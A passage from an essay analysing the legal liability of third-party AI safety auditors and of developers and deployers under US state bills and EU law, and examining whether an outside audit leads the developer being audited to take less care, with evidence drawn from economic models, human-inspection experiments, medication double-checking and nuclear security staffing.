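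| The auditor had promised to withdraw its approval after an unsafe change, learned of one and did nothing | Good, as in the pipe case |

Even in the cases that favor her, she would have to prove that a careful audit would have found the fault, and that someone would then have repaired the carts or kept them out of the corridor. Engineers can often repeat the test on a pressure vessel, but nobody may be able to repeat the audit if the developer has replaced the cart's AI model since the accident and kept no copy.

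A disclaimer would help the auditor less than it helped Grant Thornton against Barclays. In England, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and in *Hanberry* the limited promise on the seal did not protect Hearst. But an auditor can still say truthfully that it did not test for a particular danger, as UL did with toxic substances, which were beyond its expertise. An auditor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to leave the most dangerous hazards out of the contract, because it is easier to avoid liability by not testing for a hazard than by disclaiming careless work.

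Claims about general-purpose models would be harder to win. Suppose a poisoner gets help from a chatbot whose auditor had carelessly reported that it could not give such help. The auditor could blame the poisoner, but American courts are less receptive to that defence when the defendant had agreed to guard against that kind of crime. Causation would be a bigger obstacle, because the victim would have to show that the poisoner needed the chatbot's help and that the developer would have fixed or withheld the model if the auditor had reported the truth.

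That last point depends on the auditor's power. METR can criticise a developer's safety case but cannot stop a release, which makes it more like the geologists than the flying association. If the law barred developers from releasing a model that had not passed an audit, the auditor would be much closer to the inspector in *Perrett*. If the law only required an audit to take place, the answer would be less clear. Illinois courts, which may face the question once audits are compulsory there, apply section 324A but require a real undertaking. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court held that parents who had said they would not allow drinking at their son's party, but did nothing to prevent it, had not undertaken to protect a guest who died. An auditor who has started testing has done more than state an intention, so an Illinois court would probably focus on which dangers the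 auditor had agreed to test for.

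## How an audit changes the legal position of developers and deployers

The visitor with the broken hip could also sue the carts' developer and the hospital. Suppose she can show that the developer ignored three reports of carts bumping into people on crutches. The developer replies that the carts had passed an independent audit. In some places that reply would hardly matter, but under some laws and bills it could end the case.

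### From no effect to immunity

An audit matters least where liability doesn't depend on how careful the developer was. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. An audit that shows only good safety practices is therefore no defence.

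In an ordinary American negligence case, an audit is evidence of care, which the jury weighs with the other evidence. Judges have long held that defendants can still be negligent even if they did what their industry considers enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios and missed the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable.

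A *rebuttable presumption* requires the court to assume that the developer was careful until the visitor shows otherwise. Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave developers and deployers this presumption if they followed the required steps. An *affirmative defence* is stronger, because a developer who proves that the carts had a valid certificate wins even if the visitor proves that the developer was careless. California considered such a defence in 2025.

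With full *immunity*, the visitor has no claim at all. American makers of the riskiest medical devices come close to this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter had burst could not sue over its design under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on such a review. In 1996 the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a quicker check, which averaged 20 hours. Makers therefore got this protection only after a long review by a government agency, and they could not choose a more lenient reviewer. An AI audit, by contrast, may be a few weeks of testing by a firm the developer chose.

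### The protection that California dropped

California's Senate Bill 813 began near the top of this range and finished near the bottom. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls this "near total immunity".

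The best argument for the defence was that certifiers would demand "heightened care", a higher standard than negligence law requires. If certifiers enforced that standard, a certified developer would rarely be negligent, so victims would lose few good claims and developers would gain certainty. The defence also gave developers a reason to join the scheme, which was voluntary. Academics who supported the bill argued that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date better than traditional agencies could.

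But the defence would matter most when a certifier had made a mistake or a new danger had emerged. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The certifier's only penalty would be losing its designation. The committee added that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that knew of a danger might be found to have caused the harm intentionally. It also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

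The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people like the visitor, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good standards. In their view, the defence would change the result mainly where the certifier's standards were inadequate. Supporters of the defence could reply that a developer has to pay for years of litigation before a court considers the standards it followed, but that problem calls for faster cases and doesn't justify deciding them all for the developer.

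The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The new version covered only developers, so it would not have protected the company with the self-driving fleet. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would have helped developers much less than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and the same evidence would have defeated the presumption.

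In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the next version of the bill would change the type of legal protection. By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption or any replacement for it. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet, an industry group, then objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had opposed the earlier versions too, but this objection was fair, because without protection in court a developer gains little from certification except customers' trust.

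### What SB 813 says now

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. A state agency must work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and when to suspend them, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in audit reports. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Act does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

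In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this. The wording doesn't require the developer to have passed, so an audit can also help the victim. If the carts' auditor had warned the developer about crutches, the visitor could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger.

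The Act also says that failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make anyone liable, but a court could still count the failure as one sign of carelessness among several. BSA, a software industry group, warned that the bill might lead people to expect developers to use a state-designated verifier even where other checks would work better. That expectation could well arise in court, where a victim's lawyer would surely ask why a developer had not used one.

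### Stronger protection in other states' bills

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in the 2025–26 session, includes the idea that California dropped. It would create a presumption against liability for injuries and property damage caused by verified AI, but only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify. This limit improves on California's first version, because a developer whose carts had passed a test for hacking could not use that result to defend against a claim by someone the carts ran over.

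In other ways the Ohio presumption is nearly as strong as California's original defence. To overcome it, the visitor would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. She would have to show that the defendant caused her injury through conduct on a short list. The list includes recklessness, deceiving the IVO, hiding new risks from it and ignoring its orders to fix something, but not ordinary carelessness.

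The visitor might win if the developer had kept the three reports about crutches to itself. If it had passed them on and the IVO had ordered no repairs, she would probably have to prove that the developer was reckless. The developer could then largely protect itself from liability by telling the IVO about the problem instead of fixing the carts. Revoking the IVO's licence would not compensate the visitor for her hip injury, but the bill requires the state to revoke it if a verified system causes material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent. The attorney general may give the IVO a chance to correct the problem before its licence is revoked.

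The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, has a similar presumption but does not specify what evidence would overcome it, so courts would have to decide. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* more cautiously ordered a study of IVOs, due by 1 November 2026.

The table assumes that the audit covered collisions with people and that the developer was careless but not reckless.

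| Law or bill | Whom it protects | The visitor's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Anyone sued over a certified system | Loses |
| Ohio's HB 628 | Anyone sued over a verified system | Loses, unless the developer misled or disobeyed the IVO |
| Minnesota's SF 4636 | Anyone sued over a verified system | Unclear |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Developers of certified systems | Can win with ordinary evidence of carelessness |
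| SB 813 as signed | Nobody automatically | Can win, though the jury may consider the audit |

Some states reward companies for following a recognised risk framework rather than for passing an outside audit. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems built to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially following the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 Act offered a comparable defence to companies that found and fixed a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce either law, so these defences protect companies from the state but do little against a victim's negligence claim. An audit might help prove that a company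 followed the framework, but neither defence requires one.

### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois requires the largest AI developers to have an audit and gives them no protection in return. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the only one of the three to require an annual audit.

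The audit duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each year it must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The nurse's hiring tool and the hospital's carts would both fall far below the threshold for the audit duty.

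Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the company kept promises it wrote itself. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get a good report.

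Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the Act stops it from hiring a different one after a critical report. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But to protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and forbid copying or taking notes. This could make a later claim that the auditor was careless harder to prove or rebut, because neither side would have many records of what the auditor saw.

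Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The Act entitles the attorney general, on request, only to a copy with the permitted redactions.

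A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level would cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping the audit could be less than the cost of one at that level. Bad publicity might matter more than the fine to a company of this size.

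The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but it penalizes only large developers for breaking the audit rules. Its ban on misleading statements about following the framework also applies only to large developers. An auditor who signed a false report could be liable only under other laws, if at all. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, and victims cannot sue for breaches of it.

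The Act leaves existing rights and duties in place, so victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. Its wording may also help a customer who argues under section 552 that the compulsory audit is meant to protect customers, because the Act says that the auditor itself "shall produce a report". However, the developer has the duty to publish that report. A passed audit doesn't bind the attorney general, who could still penalise a developer for a breach that the auditor missed.

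### Blaming the auditor in court

A developer that gets no protection from an audit may still try to blame the auditor. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence of *comparative fault*, meaning that someone else, possibly the auditor, was partly to blame.

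In a California negligence case, each defendant can be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its share of the compensation for pain and other non-economic harm. Suppose the jury awards the visitor $200,000 for economic losses and $500,000 for pain, and assigns 60 per cent of the blame to the developer, 30 per cent to the auditor and 10 per cent to the hospital. The developer might have to pay the whole $200,000, but it owes only $300,000 of the $500,000. The auditor owes $150,000, and if it has no money, the visitor loses that amount.

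But juries can generally assign a share of the blame only to someone who is legally at fault. If the auditor had agreed to test the carts only for hacking, it probably owed the visitor no duty to test for collisions. The developer then could not shift any blame to the auditor and would have to pay more of the damages itself.

### European certificates and defective products

The EU's AI Act makes developers of "high-risk" systems show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. Hiring tools count as high-risk, but their developers do the assessment themselves. The Act requires outside checks mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Organisations called notified bodies do these checks; TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed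 these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A developer that obtains a certificate is still responsible for complying with the Act. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, a notified body that breaks its own obligations under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It must also carry liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability. Either arrangement could matter a great deal to victims if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had.

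The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume it was defective. Compliance does not create a matching presumption in the developer's favour. A certificate can therefore help a developer argue that its product was safe, but it does not shift the burden of proof. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else, such as a careless auditor, contributed to the harm. It has to pay in full and then try to recover part of the money from the auditor. This is much better for victims than the Californian rule because the developer bears the risk that the auditor cannot pay.

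The directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and data loss caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so it would not help the nurse. It also doesn't make auditors liable, so women in the position of PIP's victims would still have to rely on national law to sue a certifier.

### Whether a vendor's audit protects the hospital

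In the United States, an employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool is generally liable even if someone else built and tested it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, told employers in 2023 that they could be liable even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that its tool was fair. The commission removed that guidance in January 2025, but this did not change Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. That law excuses employers who relied in good faith on the commission's written opinion, but it contains no such excuse for relying on a vendor's audit.

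Federal guidelines from 1978 sensibly let employers rely on someone else's study of a hiring test if the jobs were similar and the evidence was sound, but not on the test's general reputation or its publisher's promotional claims. A hospital that read the full audit and checked whether it applied to nursing posts would have followed this advice, but one that relied on the word "audited" in a brochure would not.

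California's rules are more specific. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have made anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims and defences, including the testing's quality, recency and scope, and the employer's response to the results. Californian law also protects people who have had cancer. If the nurse sued there, the hospital could produce its audit on sex and race, but that would be almost no evidence of how the hospital treated applicants who had been ill.

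*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, suggests that a vendor can become liable alongside the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and been turned down every time. In July 2024 the judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the screening and rejection of applicants to its software. In May 2025 she let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and neither released the employers from their own duties. If courts adopt the agency theory more widely, the nurse could sue both the hospital and the developer, and the audit would not automatically protect either of them.

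An audit would probably help the hospital more in the visitor's case, where the question is whether it took reasonable care. Buying carts that had passed a competent test for collisions is some evidence that it did. But if porters had reported near misses and managers had kept the carts running because they were "audited", a jury could easily find the hospital negligent. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and suspend use if they find a serious risk, even if the developer holds a certificate.

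The hospital may then try to recover its money from the developer, but the outcome depends more on their contract than on the audit. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for using the product lawfully and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. If the hospital paid $120,000 a year for the hiring tool and spent $2 million settling applicants' claims, such a cap would leave it paying at least $1.88 million. A large hospital group might negotiate a higher cap or an *indemnity*, a promise by the developer to cover such claims. It could also require the developer to report major changes to the tool and pay for a new audit after each one. A small clinic would probably have to accept the standard terms.

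## Whether a second checker makes the first less careful

Liability rules affect how many accidents happen, because a company that expects to pay less for an accident has less reason to be careful. Adding an auditor who would share the cost can therefore make a developer less careful, even if the auditor is honest and competent. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and psychologists have tested whether people are less careful when someone else is also checking.

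### Splitting the cost of an accident

Suppose an accident with the hospital's robotic carts would cost 100, in any unit. The developer could test the carts thoroughly at a cost of 11, and the auditor could examine them carefully at a cost of 5. The chance of an accident depends on which of them takes care.

| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Average cost of accidents | Cost of care | Total |
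|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Auditor only | 18% | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Developer only | 10% | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Both | 4% | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The total is lowest when both take care, though only just.

A developer that has no auditor and must pay for every accident will test the carts, because spending 11 on testing cuts its average accident bill from 30 to 10. Testing leaves a 10 per cent chance of an accident.

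With an auditor, each company pays half of any loss. Testing still costs the developer 11. If the auditor is careful, testing would lower the chance of an accident from 18 to 4 per cent and the average loss by 14, but the developer would save only half of that, 7. If the auditor does nothing, testing would lower the average loss by 20 and save the developer 10, which is still less than 11. So the developer doesn't test. The auditor does its work, because spending 5 saves it half of 12, or 6. The chance of an accident is now 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without an audit.

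Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed it among people who share what they produce. Anyone who works harder makes all of the extra effort but gets only part of the benefit, so each person does too little.

No other split of the loss would make both companies careful. A company takes care only if its share of the loss, multiplied by the average loss that its care prevents, is more than the care costs. When the auditor is careful, the developer's testing costs 11 and prevents 14, so the developer's share must be more than 11/14, or about 79 per cent. When the developer is careful, the audit costs 5 and prevents 6, so the auditor's share must be more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Together these shares come to 162 per cent, which is more than the whole loss. If the developer bore 80 per cent and the auditor 20, the developer would test but the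 auditor would not take care, and the carts would be exactly as safe as with no audit.

Holmstrom's solution was to stop requiring the shares to add up to the whole, and to have an outsider run the scheme. A court could make the developer and the auditor each pay 100 after an accident, with the second 100 going to the state. Both would then take care, and nobody would need to find out which had been careless. American punitive damages can work similarly. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) includes them among rules under which the parties may together pay more than the cost of the accident.

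However, even a careful auditor would pay 100 after every accident. It would pay only 4 on average, but a small firm may fear a rare, ruinous payment much more than the average suggests. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally produce the best result when people dislike risk.

A milder approach is to make the developer pay for the whole loss and add a separate penalty of 60 for an auditor that skipped its check before an accident. The developer tests, because it now saves the full 14. If the auditor skipped the check, it would have a 10 per cent chance of paying 60, an average of 6, so it spends the 5 on checking. The chance of an accident falls to 4 per cent, and a careful auditor owes nothing. But someone has to be able to tell afterwards whether the auditor did the work. That could be hard in Illinois, where a developer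 may forbid its auditor to take notes.

| Rule | Who takes care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No audit; developer pays everything | Developer | 10% |
| Audit; each pays half | Auditor | 18% |
| Audit; developer pays everything, auditor nothing | Developer | 10% |
| Audit; developer pays everything, careless auditor pays a penalty of 60 | Both | 4% |
| Audit; neither pays | Nobody | 30% |

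The last rule is close to the near-immunity in the first version of California's SB 813. The example leaves out every other reason to be careful, such as reputation and conscience, so 30 per cent is a worst case.

### A better auditor

These results depend on the auditor being much less effective than the developer. Suppose instead that a careful audit alone would cut the chance of an accident to 8 per cent, and the other figures stay the same. With the loss split in half, the auditor still checks and the developer still doesn't test, since testing would now save it only 2. The chance of an accident is 8 per cent, lower than the 10 per cent without an audit, even though the developer has stopped testing.

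Making the developer test would also be wasteful, because testing would cost 11 and prevent an average loss of only 4. The total cost is 13 when the auditor works alone and 20 when both take care. In that case, the developer's reduced effort is a sensible transfer of responsibility to a company that does the job better and more cheaply. An observer could not tell this case from the harmful one just by seeing that the developer had cut its testing budget. They would also have to know how good the auditor was.

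The 4 per cent figure matters too. In the original example, the developer's testing alone cuts the risk to a third, and the audit alone cuts it to three-fifths. If the faults each misses were unrelated, both together would leave a risk of 30 × 1/3 × 3/5, or 6 per cent. Once the developer had tested the carts, the audit would cost 5 and prevent only 4. So the audit is worthwhile only because this auditor is rather good at finding what the developer overlooks.

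The example also assumes that both companies know the odds, decide separately, treat care as all or nothing and want only to lower their average costs. It assumes, too, that every victim claims compensation and receives it. Real companies probably know the odds least well for new AI systems, so the example is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting accident rates.

### When courts can tell who was careless

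Under the even split, each company pays half no matter how careful it was. A court might settle for this rule if it couldn't tell afterwards which company had done its work properly. Negligence law can solve this problem because a careful company doesn't have to pay.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, imagined two companies that dump waste at the same landfill. If courts set the right standard of care, and a company must pay for all the harm its carelessness caused when the other was careful, the only stable outcome is for both to be careful.

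The same holds for the carts, even if the careless company has to pay for the whole accident. If the auditor is careful, a developer that doesn't test can expect to pay 18, so it spends 11 on testing. If the developer is careful, an auditor that skips its check can expect to pay 10, so it spends 5 on the check. If both were careless and split the bill, each would expect to pay 15, so the developer would do better to spend 11 on testing and owe nothing.

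But this works only if a careless developer owes the whole loss when the auditor was careful. Kornhauser and Revesz found that companies take too little care if part of the loss is assigned to a careful party who owes nothing, leaving the victim to bear it. A careless developer that owed only half of the loss would expect to pay 9, less than the cost of testing. California juries generally avoid this problem because they can assign blame only to those legally at fault.

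Victims must also be able to prove carelessness. If they can do so in only half of cases, the developer's expected bill is again 9 and it stops testing. It will test only if victims can prove carelessness in more than 61 per cent of cases (11/18). That rate is hard to reach for AI, because even experts disagree about what adequate testing involves and the next software update may erase the evidence.

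The companies also need enough money to pay. An audit firm with assets of 40 can't pay a penalty of 60. A 10 per cent chance of losing 40 costs it 4 on average, so it would rather take that chance than spend 5 on a proper check. Kornhauser and Revesz show that one company's lack of money can even make a richer company careless, which they call a "domino" effect. If the first can't pay, the second may have to pay for the whole loss. When that bill would bankrupt it anyway, extra care saves it little. As a result, making each company liable for the whole loss can lead to less care than making each pay only its share.

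### People who share a task

In the 1968 experiment that made "diffusion of responsibility" a familiar phrase, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the voice stopped, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

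Each person was less likely to help when others were present, but this didn't necessarily make the victim worse off. If two real listeners had each independently gone for help at the 62 per cent rate, at least one would have gone about 86 per cent of the time. With five listeners at the 31 per cent rate, it would have been 84 per cent, so adding witnesses would have barely changed the victim's chance of getting help.

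These students had to decide in an emergency whether to help at all. A developer and an auditor have agreed to do particular work, so experiments on people who check the same thing one after another match their situation more closely. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so they could record how much of each board a student examined and for how long. The robot made no errors for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects.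 Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

The two groups spent about the same time searching and examined about the same area. The researchers suspect that students who worked after the robot looked at the boards less attentively, which nobody could detect from a log of hours worked. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and, on the usual two-sided test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

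The robot and student together did much better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If students kept its marks and found, on average, 3.3 of the other five, the pairs caught about 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for students on their own. Students probably checked less well after the robot, but the robot caught enough defects to more than make up for it.

In that experiment, the person who slacked worked second, as an auditor would. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, also tested people who, like a developer, worked first and knew that someone would check after them. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images.

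In the first of two experiments, with 60 people, partners could not see each other's results. Neither the first nor the second inspectors tried less hard than people working alone. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, while people working alone found 40 per cent. In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed the first inspector had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. When the marks stopped appearing in the last part of the session, pairs still found 67 per cent of the targets, compared with 36 per cent for people working alone.

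Cymek had about 20 people in each group, so could easily have missed a modest drop in effort. Still, the result is evidence that people don't automatically slack off when they know a second check is coming. Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews gave mixed results. When two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, they sometimes cut back so much that together they checked no more than one person did alone. In another experiment, people who proofread a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed an unreliable colleague did not.

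Loafing seems most likely when an auditor starts by reading a competent developer's test results. Running some tests before seeing those results would reduce that risk.

### Two nurses and one dose

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check risky medicines, so there is evidence from real wards as well as laboratories. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, and nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as what the dose should be.

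These required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to do a second check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. Nurses may check better when they think a check is worthwhile. They may also have asked for a second check when they had more time, which would have reduced errors anyway.

A trial can separate these explanations better. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs to prepare medicines with errors planted among them, with either one nurse checking or two checking separately. Two nurses found 77.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 66.3 per cent for one.

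That average combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, a second check raised the share of errors found from 63 to 83 per cent. Among less experienced nurses, the share was 73 per cent with one nurse and 67 per cent with two, a difference small enough to be chance. These nurses found 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This is the most direct evidence here that a second checker can make the first less careful, and among these nurses the effect was large enough to cancel the benefit of the second check.

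It's unclear from the simulation why experience made such a difference. Less experienced nurses may trust colleagues to catch their mistakes because they are less aware than veterans that colleagues miss things. A young company with a small safety team might similarly overestimate a famous auditor, but that is a guess.

Even an attentive second checker needs to know what to look for. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2010 simulation in which nurses used a checklist to catch medicines assigned to the wrong patient. They caught 15 per cent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. The hiring tool auditor's checklist covered sex and race but not illness.

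Checkers can also review the step that contains a mistake and still miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped before the medicine reached the patient, but it stopped none of them. In 14 of the 29, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should require double-checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies were good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. Double-checking also takes about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses at the children's hospital. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*,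 researchers argue against mandatory double-checks. The article cites a hospital that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors among 4,417 children over 40 months.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. This conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence against double-checking, which comes largely from hospitals where the second nurse mostly confirmed what the first had told her. ISMP is defending a genuinely independent check, which hospitals rarely carry out. A law that requires an audit can just as easily produce the weaker kind of check, because a regulator can more easily confirm that an audit took place than that the auditor thought independently.

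### Guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the plants less secure, for three reasons. Guards might shirk because they expected their colleagues to act. Plant operators might take more risks because they felt protected, which Sagan called overcompensation. And a "common-mode error" might occur, in which one fault disables several safeguards together. Each new guard, for example, is one more person who might secretly work for the attackers and sabotage the whole defence.

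Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much Sagan's argument about shirking depended on its numbers. Sagan's illustration starts with a lone guard who is 75 per cent effective. Each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, a force of two is 84 per cent effective and a force of three is 83 per cent effective. With six guards, the effectiveness of each guard and of the whole force falls to zero.

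Bunn also tried assuming instead that each new guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.85, the force reaches about 92 per cent effectiveness and then slowly declines. With 0.95, it quickly becomes almost 100 per cent effective. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since experienced people around the world secure facilities with large numbers of guards. He also pointed out that guards may run away if they expect to lose, so adding colleagues could make each of them more effective. Nobody had published data that could settle the question, and he proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that plants already ran.

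Sagan's own numbers are fairly reassuring about shirking in a system with one developer and one auditor. A second guard helps even under his pessimistic assumption. Each guard's effectiveness would have to fall from 75 per cent to below 50 per cent before the pair did worse than one guard alone. Shirking would be a bigger worry if a model had to pass six reviews and every reviewer expected another to do the difficult part.

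Common-mode error is the more serious problem for AI audits. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force and found that common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened those errors, while overcompensation did not make it backfire. A developer and an auditor that use the same benchmark can overlook the same danger, and the audit then adds confidence but little information. Each auditor with deep access is also another person who could leak or steal the model, just as each extra guard could turn out to be disloyal.

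### From people to companies

Companies may loaf less than people do in experiments, partly because a company is easier to identify than one of several bystanders. Karau and Williams's 1993 research review linked loafing to situations in which nobody can tell who contributed what, whereas an audit report names both the auditor and the company. Either can also lose customers after a serious failure, while the students in the experiment got course credit however many defects they found.

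Companies may also reduce their own checking more deliberately than individuals do. The students who missed more defects said they had worked hard and felt responsible, and they probably meant it. But a manager with a limited budget can decide to cut a round of tests for every product because the auditor will run something similar. The economic model describes that decision better than a laboratory experiment does. The experiments tell us more about the engineers and auditors who run the remaining tests, since they are individuals sharing a task. Field trials of auditing are needed to show how the two effects combine.

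The best reply, which Brundage and colleagues also make, is that an audit can make a developer more careful, because the auditor may expose its mistakes before anyone gets hurt. There is a hint of this in Cymek's second experiment, where inspectors who checked first and knew that their partner would see their marks spent about 17 per cent longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

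Adding exposure to the example of the carts can change the developer's decision. Under the even split, with a careful auditor, testing leaves the developer 4 worse off than not testing. If a failed audit would delay the launch and cost the developer more than 4, the developer will test.

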